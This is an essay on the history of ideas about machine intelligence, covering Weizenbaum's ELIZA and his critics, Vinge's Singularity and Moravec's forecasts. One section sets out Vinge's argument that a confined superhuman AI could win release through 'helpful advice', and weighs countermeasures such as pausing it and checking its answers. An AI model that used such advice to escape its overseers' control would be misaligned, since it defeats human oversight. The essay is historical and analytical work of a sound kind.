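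ELIZA, which he published in 1966, did the same for conversation. The program looks for a keyword in what the user types, splits the sentence around it, swaps "my" for "your", and fits the pieces into a stock reply. If the user types that her mother takes care of her, it can ask who else in her family takes care of her. If it finds no keyword, it asks her to go on or returns to something she mentioned earlier. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly restates what patients say. The role suited the program because such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid.

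Weizenbaum had expected people to see through ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described three shocks. The first, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), was that practising psychiatrists believed ELIZA's DOCTOR script could grow into an almost fully automatic psychotherapy. The second was that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The third was that people took ELIZA as proof that computers could understand ordinary language, though he had taken care to show that it understood nothing.

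He first explained why this worried him in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an essay for *Science* (Weizenbaum, 1972). He compared the computer with the microscope, which had changed how people saw themselves by leading them to stop thinking of disease as a punishment from God. He expected the computer to change how people saw themselves too, and for the worse, and a colleague had already called the brain "merely a meat machine".

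The essay also makes a more practical complaint about the huge systems that teams of programmers had spent years patching together for the government and the military, such as the ones that selected targets in Vietnam. By the time officials relied on such a system, most of its programmers had left and nobody understood it. Weizenbaum contrasted this with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. If Mathlab gives an answer that looks wrong and the program has no bug, the user must disagree with a particular piece of mathematics and can check it. A patchwork system rests on no theory, so there is nothing to check, and no one is responsible anymore for "what the machine says". His complaint fits today's neural networks better than it fit the programs of 1972, which at least consisted of instructions that somebody had written.

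### The argument of the book

Readers often remember *Computer Power and Human Reason* as a book about what computers will never do. Weizenbaum's argument is different:

1. Nobody can set a limit, in principle, on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. Any intelligence gets its knowledge of the world from its own history, and a computer's history cannot be a human one.
3. However great a computer's intelligence is, it will therefore be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
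4. The work of a judge or a psychiatrist falls within that range. A computer might sometimes reach the correct decision there, but only, in a passage that Berry quotes, "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".
5. People therefore ought not to give computers such work.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which assumes that the basis of a decision matters as well as the result. Weizenbaum asserted this premise more than he defended it. It is plausible for a court, because a defendant is owed reasons that other people can examine. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would wrong the defendant even if the verdict were correct. The premise is much less plausible for reading an X-ray, where most patients would accept an inhuman method that found more tumours.

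It is also hard to say how alien to human life a decision-maker can be before it is unfit to make decisions about people. A rich judge may know very little about the life of a poor defendant, and the usual remedy is to make the judge listen. Weizenbaum could answer that both have at least been children and will die. Language models make the question harder, because they learn from an enormous amount of what people have written about their own lives. Learning from those accounts isn't the same as having lived a life, but a model can now describe grief accurately, and it is no longer obvious which tasks require having lost a parent and which require only knowing what the loss is like.

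Weizenbaum offered two practical rules. He would renounce any project that put a computer in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and any whose side effects were irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs that reason like human specialists, found the second rule useless. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. His objection holds for research on energy or transport, where people can usually change course later, but not for a machine successor, which is about as irreversible as a side effect can be.

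Buchanan also thought the book's underlying moral premise, that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, was hard to apply. Voters, for instance, want officials to treat them as anonymous units. Weizenbaum told scientists to refuse work that their "inner voice" condemned. Buchanan replied that nobody else can hear that voice, so knowing that a scientist has consulted it gives others little reassurance.

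### McCarthy's charges and Weizenbaum's answers

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and later recommended *Mind Children* to its publisher, had a personal reason to dislike Weizenbaum's book. In it, Weizenbaum recalled that McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. McCarthy wrote a hostile review. Weizenbaum's reply, *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), restates the charges one at a time. It survives among McCarthy's computer files from April of that year.

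Some criticisms of Weizenbaum's book deserved no answer because, even if true, they had no bearing on whether a computer should practise psychotherapy. McCarthy had attributed the book to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called such tactics "simply indecent".

McCarthy also misread the book. He listed as its first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, but Weizenbaum quoted the page where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on their intelligence. McCarthy also claimed that Weizenbaum advised researchers to give up on any problem they hadn't solved in twenty years, when Weizenbaum had warned against concluding from present ignorance that something is impossible. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in an email that September that McCarthy seemed unwilling to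 change the review. By the following January, McCarthy had conceded in print that the book put no limit on the problems computers could solve, except those that required understanding humans.

McCarthy had the stronger case on psychotherapy. He asked what objection there could be to a program that cured people, assuming that therapy is sometimes worth doing. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does terrible harm. However, doctors turned against lobotomy because they could see what it did to patients, and McCarthy wanted to settle such questions by weighing the harm against the benefit. Weizenbaum's real fear was that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. This might be true, but he wrote as if it were certain in advance, when somebody could find out by asking patients.

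The two also argued about knowledge. McCarthy asked what ways there were to gain it besides science, and Weizenbaum asked in reply whether McCarthy knew through science that his children were his own. This is a good debating point but not a deep one, because a man usually has ordinary evidence that he is the father of his children, and a blood test can prove him wrong. Weizenbaum had a stronger argument when he said that science gives an impoverished view of life only when people treat it as the sole legitimate view, since a society can't determine by experiment which decisions it should leave to judges.

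Weizenbaum wrote in the book that people who know "who and what they are" don't need to ask how they should act. McCarthy found this sentence "menacing" and expected a priesthood to grow up to interpret it. His reaction puzzled Weizenbaum, who had meant that nobody needs experts in order to behave well. "Menacing" seems too strong, but the sentence doesn't help when two people who both know who they are disagree, as McCarthy and Weizenbaum did.

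They also disagreed about speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding. Weizenbaum denied writing that the department wanted it to listen to telephone calls. He had written that its sponsors saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and added his own opinion that governments would use it for snooping once it existed. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed his prediction by showing that the National Security Agency was turning phone calls into searchable text.

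The file ends with a message to Edward Fredkin of MIT, apparently from McCarthy. Weizenbaum had quoted a memo but declined to name its author, saying the author had given permission to quote it on that condition. McCarthy was checking whether this was true.

### Lederberg, Buchanan and Kuipers

Other reviewers were calmer. Stanford published three of the reviews together that November in *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports*, catalogued under Knuth, Buchanan and colleagues (1976). The three reviewers were McCarthy, Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with a Nobel Prize.

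An early draft, Lederberg's *Weizenbaum book* (1976), picks out what is probably the best point in Weizenbaum's book, that compassion and judgment rest on knowledge of the world that comes from a lifetime of being human, or "in a word, of having shared love". Lederberg thought it unlikely that machines would ever have this, and undesirable for people to try to give it to them. He rejected the further suggestion that the human brain is fundamentally incomprehensible. Biologists had once thought the same about how cells reproduce, and he blamed that belief for long delays in working out the structure of DNA.

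Lederberg also doubted that programmers could solve the hardest problems by writing out every instruction. He proposed that they start a program off and let it grow more complex by itself. He warned that a clever original design would not be reason enough to trust the result, which would be "another experiment, to be validated only by experience". People who train neural networks now have to test what they produce for the same reason.

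Buchanan proposed a remedy for programs that nobody understands. He wrote that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and that a competent manager remains able and willing to overrule it. Weizenbaum told him that the review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, and that he would not find the time. That is a pity, because Buchanan had dealt with the complaint about responsibility better than McCarthy had. His proposal would not have satisfied Weizenbaum about psychotherapy, where even a perfectly transparent program would be taking the place of a person.

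Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought that Weizenbaum's book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh, sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers. He gave this view in Kuipers, McCarthy and Weizenbaum's *Computer power and human reason* (1976), an exchange printed in a newsletter for AI researchers. The physicist Daniel Greenberger complained to *Physics Today* that it had chosen McCarthy, one of the book's targets, to review it. Greenberger's *Book-review complaint* (1977) called this "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

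### "A losing game"

Weizenbaum set no limit in principle on machine intelligence, but he remained scornful about its prospects in practice. In 1983 he reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck about Japan's plan for intelligent computers, for The New York Review of Books. The pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would soon handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to. In his review, Weizenbaum called this ambition as absurd as it had been 25 years before.

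Weizenbaum gave more attention to a robot that Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined for old people. It would bathe them, feed them and listen to their stories without getting bored. He objected that its makers would be programming it to lie, since it would claim to enjoy stories that meant nothing to it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had also reported that many patients would rather talk to a computer than to a doctor. Weizenbaum accepted this and asked what was wrong with the doctors.

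In 1998 he discussed Moravec and Minsky with the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, who later published the conversation in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen, 2023). Pörksen asked whether anyone had to take their ideas seriously. Weizenbaum replied that people did not need to fear that superior robots would one day keep them as pets, because such machines, if possible at all, were many generations away. He called debating their feasibility "a losing game" that only spurred new and perhaps equally undesirable developments. But he took the ideas themselves very seriously, because they spread a picture of human beings as information processors that a robot could replace, and this picture was already changing how people thought.

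Weizenbaum objected to the claim that a person is "nothing more than" a processor of information. He accepted that scientists understand everything through comparisons, and that this one can be useful. He also rejected Pörksen's suggestion that the failures of AI should give people new confidence in themselves. He argued that anyone who takes pride in what machines can't do has made the machine "the measure of the human being", and will have to give up that pride when the machine improves.

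Weizenbaum's refusal to discuss feasibility was shrewd, because it protected his position from later events, as Penrose's was not. His forecast of many generations has done badly. Less than thirty years after the interview, machines can already do a great deal in mathematics and programming, though they still cannot do everything a person can. The refusal also had a drawback. Anybody who thinks the machines may arrive soon has to ask how to keep them under control, and he had almost nothing to offer on that. He had even treated the question as a symptom. In the 1972 essay, a simple man asks whether we need these systems, while technology asks "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" Alignment researchers work on the second question, which is one reason they seldom build on his work.

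### The comparison with Nazism

Pörksen reminded Weizenbaum that he had once accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and said he didn't see the purpose of the analogy. Weizenbaum replied first that everyone is a product of history, and that it was no surprise if "a German Jew" noticed this likeness and somebody else noticed a different one. He had long made such comparisons. His 1983 review opens with a quotation in which he blanked out the reference to the computer, so that readers could see how well "national socialism" would fit in its place.

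Pörksen pressed him on what Nazi racial mania could have in common with the fantasies of an AI professor. Weizenbaum granted that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but he saw common ground in the degradation of human beings and in the dream of a perfect new man, to be created at all costs. He added that man is no longer there at the end of Moravec's process. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and in his view the metaphor made mass murder seem legitimate. He thought "meat machine" would work the same way, because nobody has to respect a meat machine. Pörksen objected that people are not at the mercy of a metaphor and go on feeling and acting as individuals. Weizenbaum replied by pointing to the crowds that had shouted "Sieg Heil".

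The comparison with the Nazis fails as an account of what Moravec proposed. The Nazis picked out particular groups and murdered them, while Moravec didn't propose killing anyone. He thought competition would push people aside, but he suggested that anyone who wanted to could move their mind into a machine, and his later writings set aside a comfortable reserve for the rest. His metaphor also covers everyone, including himself, whereas calling some people vermin is meant to set them apart from the speaker.

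The claim about causes is harder to judge. Lederberg had already called it confused in 1976, when he found a version of it in the book. He argued that the people behind the most savage tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, never thought human beings were mere mechanisms. They believed in a special life force, of which one people or creed had more than its share. Lederberg also said that people who study the mechanical basis of life are too absorbed in it for holy wars. That is far too kind to them, since Stalin's government was officially materialist. But he was right that belief in something sacred in human life has not prevented massacres.

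The Nazis' killing of disabled patients in hospitals would have been a better example for Weizenbaum than the vermin. Nazi propaganda presented those patients as an expense, with figures for what each one cost the state. The Nazis measured these people's lives by what they produced and concluded that some were not worth keeping. Moravec's description of humans as a "parasitic drag" on the first societies in space reflects the same way of thinking, though he did not draw that conclusion.

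One part of Weizenbaum's argument does not depend on any reference to the Nazis. He said that machine metaphors make the possible end of humanity "seemingly bearable", which fairly describes how Moravec's case works. If everything that matters about people is information, and the machines keep that information, then very little is lost when the people are gone. Anyone who thinks more would be lost has to say what it is. Weizenbaum's answer, the second step of his 1976 argument, was that every human being is the result of a particular life, lived at one time and in one society. By the time of the interview, he was also willing to call what would be lost a mystery and not explain it further.

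### Kling's objection: who would pay for it?

A few months after the interview, on 6 March 1999, more than 300 people filled an auditorium at Indiana University for a "Symposium on Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?" Three new books had prompted it, including Moravec's *Robot* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Gary Chapman described the meeting in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*

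Chapman also quoted Kuipers, by then head of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, whose views had moved somewhat closer to Weizenbaum's. Kuipers called AI one of the half-dozen greatest challenges in science and thought people had a duty to investigate the mind. But he said that knowing how to split the atom doesn't mean we should build a nuclear arsenal that could destroy life.

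The organiser, Rob Kling, raised an objection that Weizenbaum had not used, asking where superintelligent machines would come from: "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" If companies build them, companies must want them, and he saw little sign of that. Manufacturers wanted robot arms, and hospitals wanted programs that knew about medicine. There was hardly any demand for a machine that could think about everything. Kling added that most people's trouble with computers came from the machines' stupidity, and an example was coming in the year 2000, because much old software stored only the last two digits of the year.

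The objection was sensible in 1999, but it has turned out to be wrong about demand. Firms bought narrow programs then because no other kind worked, so their purchases were not evidence of what they would have liked. Developers later found that a single large model, trained on all sorts of text, could do many specialised jobs, often better than programs written for just one of them. Training such a model is extremely expensive, but the company that owns it can spread the cost over everyone who uses it to summarise contracts, debug programs or translate letters. As of 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and several of its suppliers say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

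Kling was right that companies would build the machines and that what customers pay for would shape them. His description of the market still fits most factories, where the typical robot is an arm that repeats one job.

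## Vinge: a future that people cannot predict

Moravec described in some detail what superior machines would do with the world. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, doubted that anybody could predict this. He thought people could forecast the future only while the most intelligent minds were human, and he called the point when that ends the Singularity.

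### A writer's problem

Vinge first ran into this problem when writing fiction. In the 1960s he wanted to write about a man with greatly increased intelligence, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character cleverer than the author needs ideas that the author cannot think of, whereas an author can make a character richer or stronger just by saying so.

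The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes Vinge as recalling that he first used the term *Singularity* on a scientific panel in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that science fiction writers already felt the effect, because they needed a nuclear war in between to set a story more than a century ahead and keep its world intelligible.

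In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graph goes to infinity. The *SF Encyclopedia*'s entry *Singularity* (2023) adds that the equation stops giving physically useful results there. Physicists usually take the singularity inside a black hole as a sign that their theory has broken down. Vinge's term works best in the same way, as a name for the point where a method of forecasting fails. Progress does not have to become infinitely fast for that to happen.

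In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), his novel about the Singularity, Vinge avoids the writer's problem by leaving the event out. The characters travel one way into the future inside "bobbles", force fields in which no time passes. According to Kirkus Reviews, everybody outside the bobbles vanishes in the 23rd century, after various wars and great leaps in technology. The survivors come out to an empty planet and argue about what happened. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a study of recent science fiction, lists the theories they reject, including alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war.

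One character offers another explanation for humanity's disappearance. He says that by 2200 people could increase their own intelligence. By the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal they could state without contradiction, and fifty years later they would have been striving for things that nobody from an earlier time could understand. So he thinks it absurd to call their disappearance an extinction.

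His reasoning is weaker than it sounds. He extrapolates from two thousand years of progress to conclude that such extrapolation breaks down, and his only physical evidence is an empty planet, which extinction would also explain. Vinge himself argued similarly in an interview with *Wired*, Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (1995). He suggested that people see no sign of other civilisations in the universe because those civilisations have become too strange to interact with. Their self-destruction would explain the silence equally well.

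### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge gave the idea its full statement in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in a Holiday Inn near Cleveland. Moravec spoke there too. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear:

- People may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
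- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But he noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so all three might fail if hardware stopped improving.

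Vinge opened with the prediction "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The later date was seven years beyond 2023, when the thirty years from 1993 would end. Two years later he told Kelly that the Singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were true, or by about 2045.

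The boldest forecasts of late 2026 fall near the end of Vinge's 1993 range. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, gave a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expected rapid progress but did not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

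Vinge based his dates largely on the growth of computing power, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, so they were not independent of Moravec's. He also reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants there accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people supposed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware, with many false starts.

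Vinge said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complicated chips. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept rising.

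The signs he listed for the other case are less useful, because people could have found similar ones in most decades of the twentieth century. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. He thought that by 1993 such ideas took about eighteen months to spread, but admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

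### Why the change would be fast

Vinge's argument about speed starts from evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such trials on much faster hardware would have a similar advantage over people. It could also create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge thought that the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first such mind, or even a day or two.

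The comparison works best for problems that can be solved by thinking alone. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thought and 10 days of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in about eight seconds but still waits 10 days, so it completes the project only ten times faster. The speedup would be much larger in mathematics, which involves almost no waiting, than in drug testing, which is mostly waiting. A better mind would also choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but Vinge gave no reason to think it could do without them. He also assumed without argument, as Good had, that each improvement leaves the next one about as easy to find.

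Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence but had not followed through to its worst consequences. Good had hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge replied that a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The analogy leaves out that humans, unlike those animals, would have had a part in designing the intelligence that surpassed them.

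The two ideas also differ in that Good's explosion concerns how fast machines' abilities grow, while Vinge's Singularity concerns what people can know about the result. People could foresee the outcome of an explosion if they knew the machine's goals and those goals stayed the same. Machines could also become impossible for people to understand over a century, without an explosion.

### Extinction, and what might be worse

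Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility but didn't estimate how likely it was. He also repeated a remark by Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful machinery might decide they no longer needed citizens. That danger comes from the people who control the machines and doesn't require a superhuman mind.

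Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to think of all the ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilisation would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but so devoted to their task that they would be in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the nearest things to human beings that remained.

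Good feared a zombie world in which nobody is conscious, whereas the future Vinge feared is worst if its minds are conscious. Moravec's idea of inheritance guarantees little against that future, because a mind that exists only to filter signals could also be descended from human culture.

Vinge found some hope in a rule he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." In his list of sources, he said he could not find where Good had written it and asked readers for help. A powerful mind might follow the rule because it could one day meet a more powerful one. But its kindness to us would protect it only if the more powerful mind knew about that kindness and cared. Vinge admitted that the rule's payoff was hard to express in game theory, and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule.

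### Confinement and built-in rules

Drexler had proposed that people keep superhuman machines inside physical barriers or bind them with rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement could not work even in principle. He asked the reader to imagine being locked up at home, with only limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one week for the captors is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" in that time that happened to lead to release.

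The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits this argument to Vinge, though the machine in Good's 1970 scenario also gets its way by giving advice. The problem in both cases is that people build the machine for its answers, and an answer that changes what they do gives it some influence over them.

Vinge's version overstates the prisoner's advantage in two ways. People can pause a computer between questions, which they cannot do to a human captive, so that it gains no extra time to plan. They can also accept only answers they know how to check. If a simple program has verified a mathematical proof, people can safely believe the proof whatever the motives of the mind that found it. Neither precaution helps much with advice on running a company or a war, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it.

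The prisoner in the example is also only a fast human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity, for him, meant a difference in the quality of thought. He doubted that a dog's mind running at great speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight, and he thought that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. He could not say exactly how, so his example leaves out this harder case. The example also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave.

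Vinge's objection to built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, was economic. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would favour the dangerous version. He did not argue that such rules were impossible to write, and he called Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free.

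The premise that safety always reduces ability is too strong. A machine that understands what its owner meant is both safer and more useful than one that takes every order literally, and customers will pay more for it. Some restrictions do reduce ability, such as making a machine wait for permission before it acts. Vinge's argument applies to those, and he was probably right that a maker in a hurry would be tempted to drop them.

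### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge preferred what he called intelligence amplification, in which people would use computers to extend their own minds rather than build separate machine ones. He thought this was already happening, mostly unnoticed, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also expected it to be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

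Vinge suggested projects that computer scientists could start at once. They could design programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving answers, and treat the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Brain implants might carry 100 bits a second, which is slow for a computer but would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second but would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. He wondered whether the connection would work better if it were in place while the brain formed, and proposed trying this on animal embryos.

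He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a strong team could beat a program playing alone. Programs have since become so good that the human partner adds almost nothing. This is a difficulty for Vinge's plan, because if the machine keeps improving and the human doesn't, amplification gradually turns into the autonomous AI it was supposed to replace.

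Moravec described a similar process at the same symposium in his talk *Pigs in Cyberspace*, published in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). The talk is about people who have moved their minds into a world of computers. Moravec compared such a person, among programs designed for that world, to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, people would be tempted to replace their minds part by part with better programs, and Moravec concluded that nobody could call the result human.

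Vinge had hoped that amplification would offer clearly safer ways to reach the Singularity, but by the end of his list he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. In this argument, the danger comes from the same continuity between people and their successors that Moravec and Minsky found comforting.

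Vinge worried about even the best outcome, in which humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. People might then live for as long as the universe lasts. But Vinge thought that a mind of fixed size would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and that one that kept growing would stop resembling the person it had been. He told Kelly that growing a million or a billion times bigger was beginning to sound like death. Kelly said that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said it was also "the end of Kevin Kelly". He compared Kelly's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which would still colour a bath but after enough dilutions would be like a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

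Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought depended on separate, unchanging minds that could communicate only in limited ways. He may be right about promises and property, which require someone to remain the same person, but his claim is much less plausible for suffering. A mind that spends its existence in misery as part of a larger one is badly off however much it can communicate with other minds, and Vinge had treated such a fate as bad a few pages earlier.

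### Warnings about the unknowable

Vinge told Kelly that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this would leave his warnings without a basis. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, there is no more reason to fear extinction than to expect paradise, and no way to improve the odds. He would also have had no basis for predicting that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech, or that they would copy and merge parts of themselves, yet he predicted both.

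*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, but that the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible". In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson objected to Vinge's claim that people cannot predict the future. They said it was too strong and stopped people from thinking.

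A weaker version of Vinge's claim holds, which is that people can't foresee what a superhuman mind will invent, but they can expect it to get what it wants when its aims conflict with theirs. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the opponent does. But the player can predict the result, because they know the opponent is trying to win. Whether people would go extinct, be kept in a kind of nature reserve or end up with something better depends on the superhuman mind's aims, and Vinge had no information about those.

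On this reading, most of Vinge's warnings are consistent with his main claim. He said he had "only analogies to point to" when describing the arrival of the Singularity, and he presented extinction as one possibility among several. In his comparison with rabbits, he made a stronger claim, that people will lose control. He based that prediction on the difference in ability, which does not require knowing the machines' plans.

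Moravec extended his trend lines past the point where Vinge thought forecasting stopped. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he estimated that a person and their surroundings would take 10¹⁸ bits to store, so a city of a million would take 10²⁴. At one bit per hundred atoms, the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ such cities. An estimate like this gives a rough scale for how much the matter could store, regardless of what minds control it.

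Moravec's account of what they would do with the space is much less secure, because it assumes that they would go on competing, and he had no trend line to support that. Marc Millis of NASA, who took notes on the discussion, recorded that the audience challenged this assumption. They asked whether practically immortal beings would keep an instinct for survival, or might become addicted to artificial pleasures and lose interest in the outside world.

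In the closing panel, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that "design" might be too strong a word. Developers of the largest systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, then keeping whatever worked best. He said that the makers of a mind produced this way would not understand it, even if it was only as intelligent as a human, just as parents do not understand the minds of their children. Moravec added that the vision programs of the 1970s had a few settings that people adjusted by hand, while the best programs of 1993 had several thousand, which another program adjusted.

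This gives a second reason why people might fail to predict a machine, and it applies even before the machine is cleverer than they are. It also makes the Singularity look less like a wall, because developers can test a system they don't understand and learn a good deal about how it behaves, as long as it isn't capable enough to mislead them.

Vinge still tried to predict parts of the future. When the panel discussed whether robots would compete at all, he said that the first successful ones would probably be built by makers with a motive to make them competitive. In the paper, he compared the Singularity to an avalanche that people cannot stop but may be able to start in a better or worse way. Choosing the better way requires some knowledge of where each would lead, and he conceded that the right choice might not be clear.

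## Usenet and the extropians: becoming the machines

Vinge hoped that people would extend their own minds instead of building separate ones. In the early 1990s, readers of Moravec and Drexler discussed a similar idea on Usenet and on a Californian mailing list. Many of them cared more about how a person could join the machines, and what would happen to everyone else, than about whether machines would take over.

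### What survives from Usenet

Online discussion of AI began as a service for researchers. Kenneth Laws of SRI International, a research institute in California, started a moderated e-mail digest in April 1983. Its first issue, *AIList Digest V1 #1* (Laws, 1983), contained statistics on conference papers and a request for report abstracts. Usenet had a wider public, and many regulars of its nanotechnology group, sci.nanotech, expected the technology to let them live for a very long time. In September 1992 a sceptic there demanded practical results. Rob Jellinghaus (1992) replied in *Re: Rere:Snowballing tomk* that the people doing the real research were too busy to post much, and that the group was for informal discussion. He added that a "sizable subset" of nanotechnology enthusiasts believed in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them; these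 enthusiasts expected to be alive when the machines arrived.

Some of the posts were about making that future more attractive. In May 1992 Robin Hanson, an AI researcher at NASA who later became an economist, noted in *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992) that the usual descriptions of uploading repelled people, and he blamed the speed. A brain running on a desktop computer might think millions of times faster than we do, and could rarely slow down enough to enjoy an ordinary body. He thought that very small bodies might help, and later worked out the details. A person 7 millimetres tall is about 1/260 the height of an adult and can move about 260 times faster, so a brain running at 260 times normal speed would feel at home in that body. It would also give off about 16 watts, enough to make it glow "like Tinkerbell" unless it lived underwater.

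That October a Usenet reader posted the text of Moravec's talk *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which was bleaker about how people would fare. Moravec (1992) imagined programs and uploaded humans earning their living in a market where the necessities are memory and computing time. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. A few humans might survive unchanged by making "human-flavored art". Google's copy of the post shows no replies.

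In January 1993 Malcolm McMahon, writing from the University of Warwick, posted a long message that was mostly about how tiny machines might build a car on its owner's drive. In the last paragraph of *Re: Surviving*, McMahon (1993) called the question of where an AI would get its motivations important and neglected. People seemed to assume that it would have a copy of human motivations, and in that case, he thought, "we'd be in big trouble". He did not say why, but the remark is awkward for anyone who favours uploading, because an upload has human motivations by design.

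The record for comp.ai.philosophy, where people argued about whether machines could think, is weaker on this subject. In 2003 one participant recalled that Minsky used to post there often "before the bots took over", and Minsky (2003) then posted to explain what early AI researchers had been trying to build. These posts are evidence that he took part, but they don't record what he said there in the 1990s about machines replacing people.

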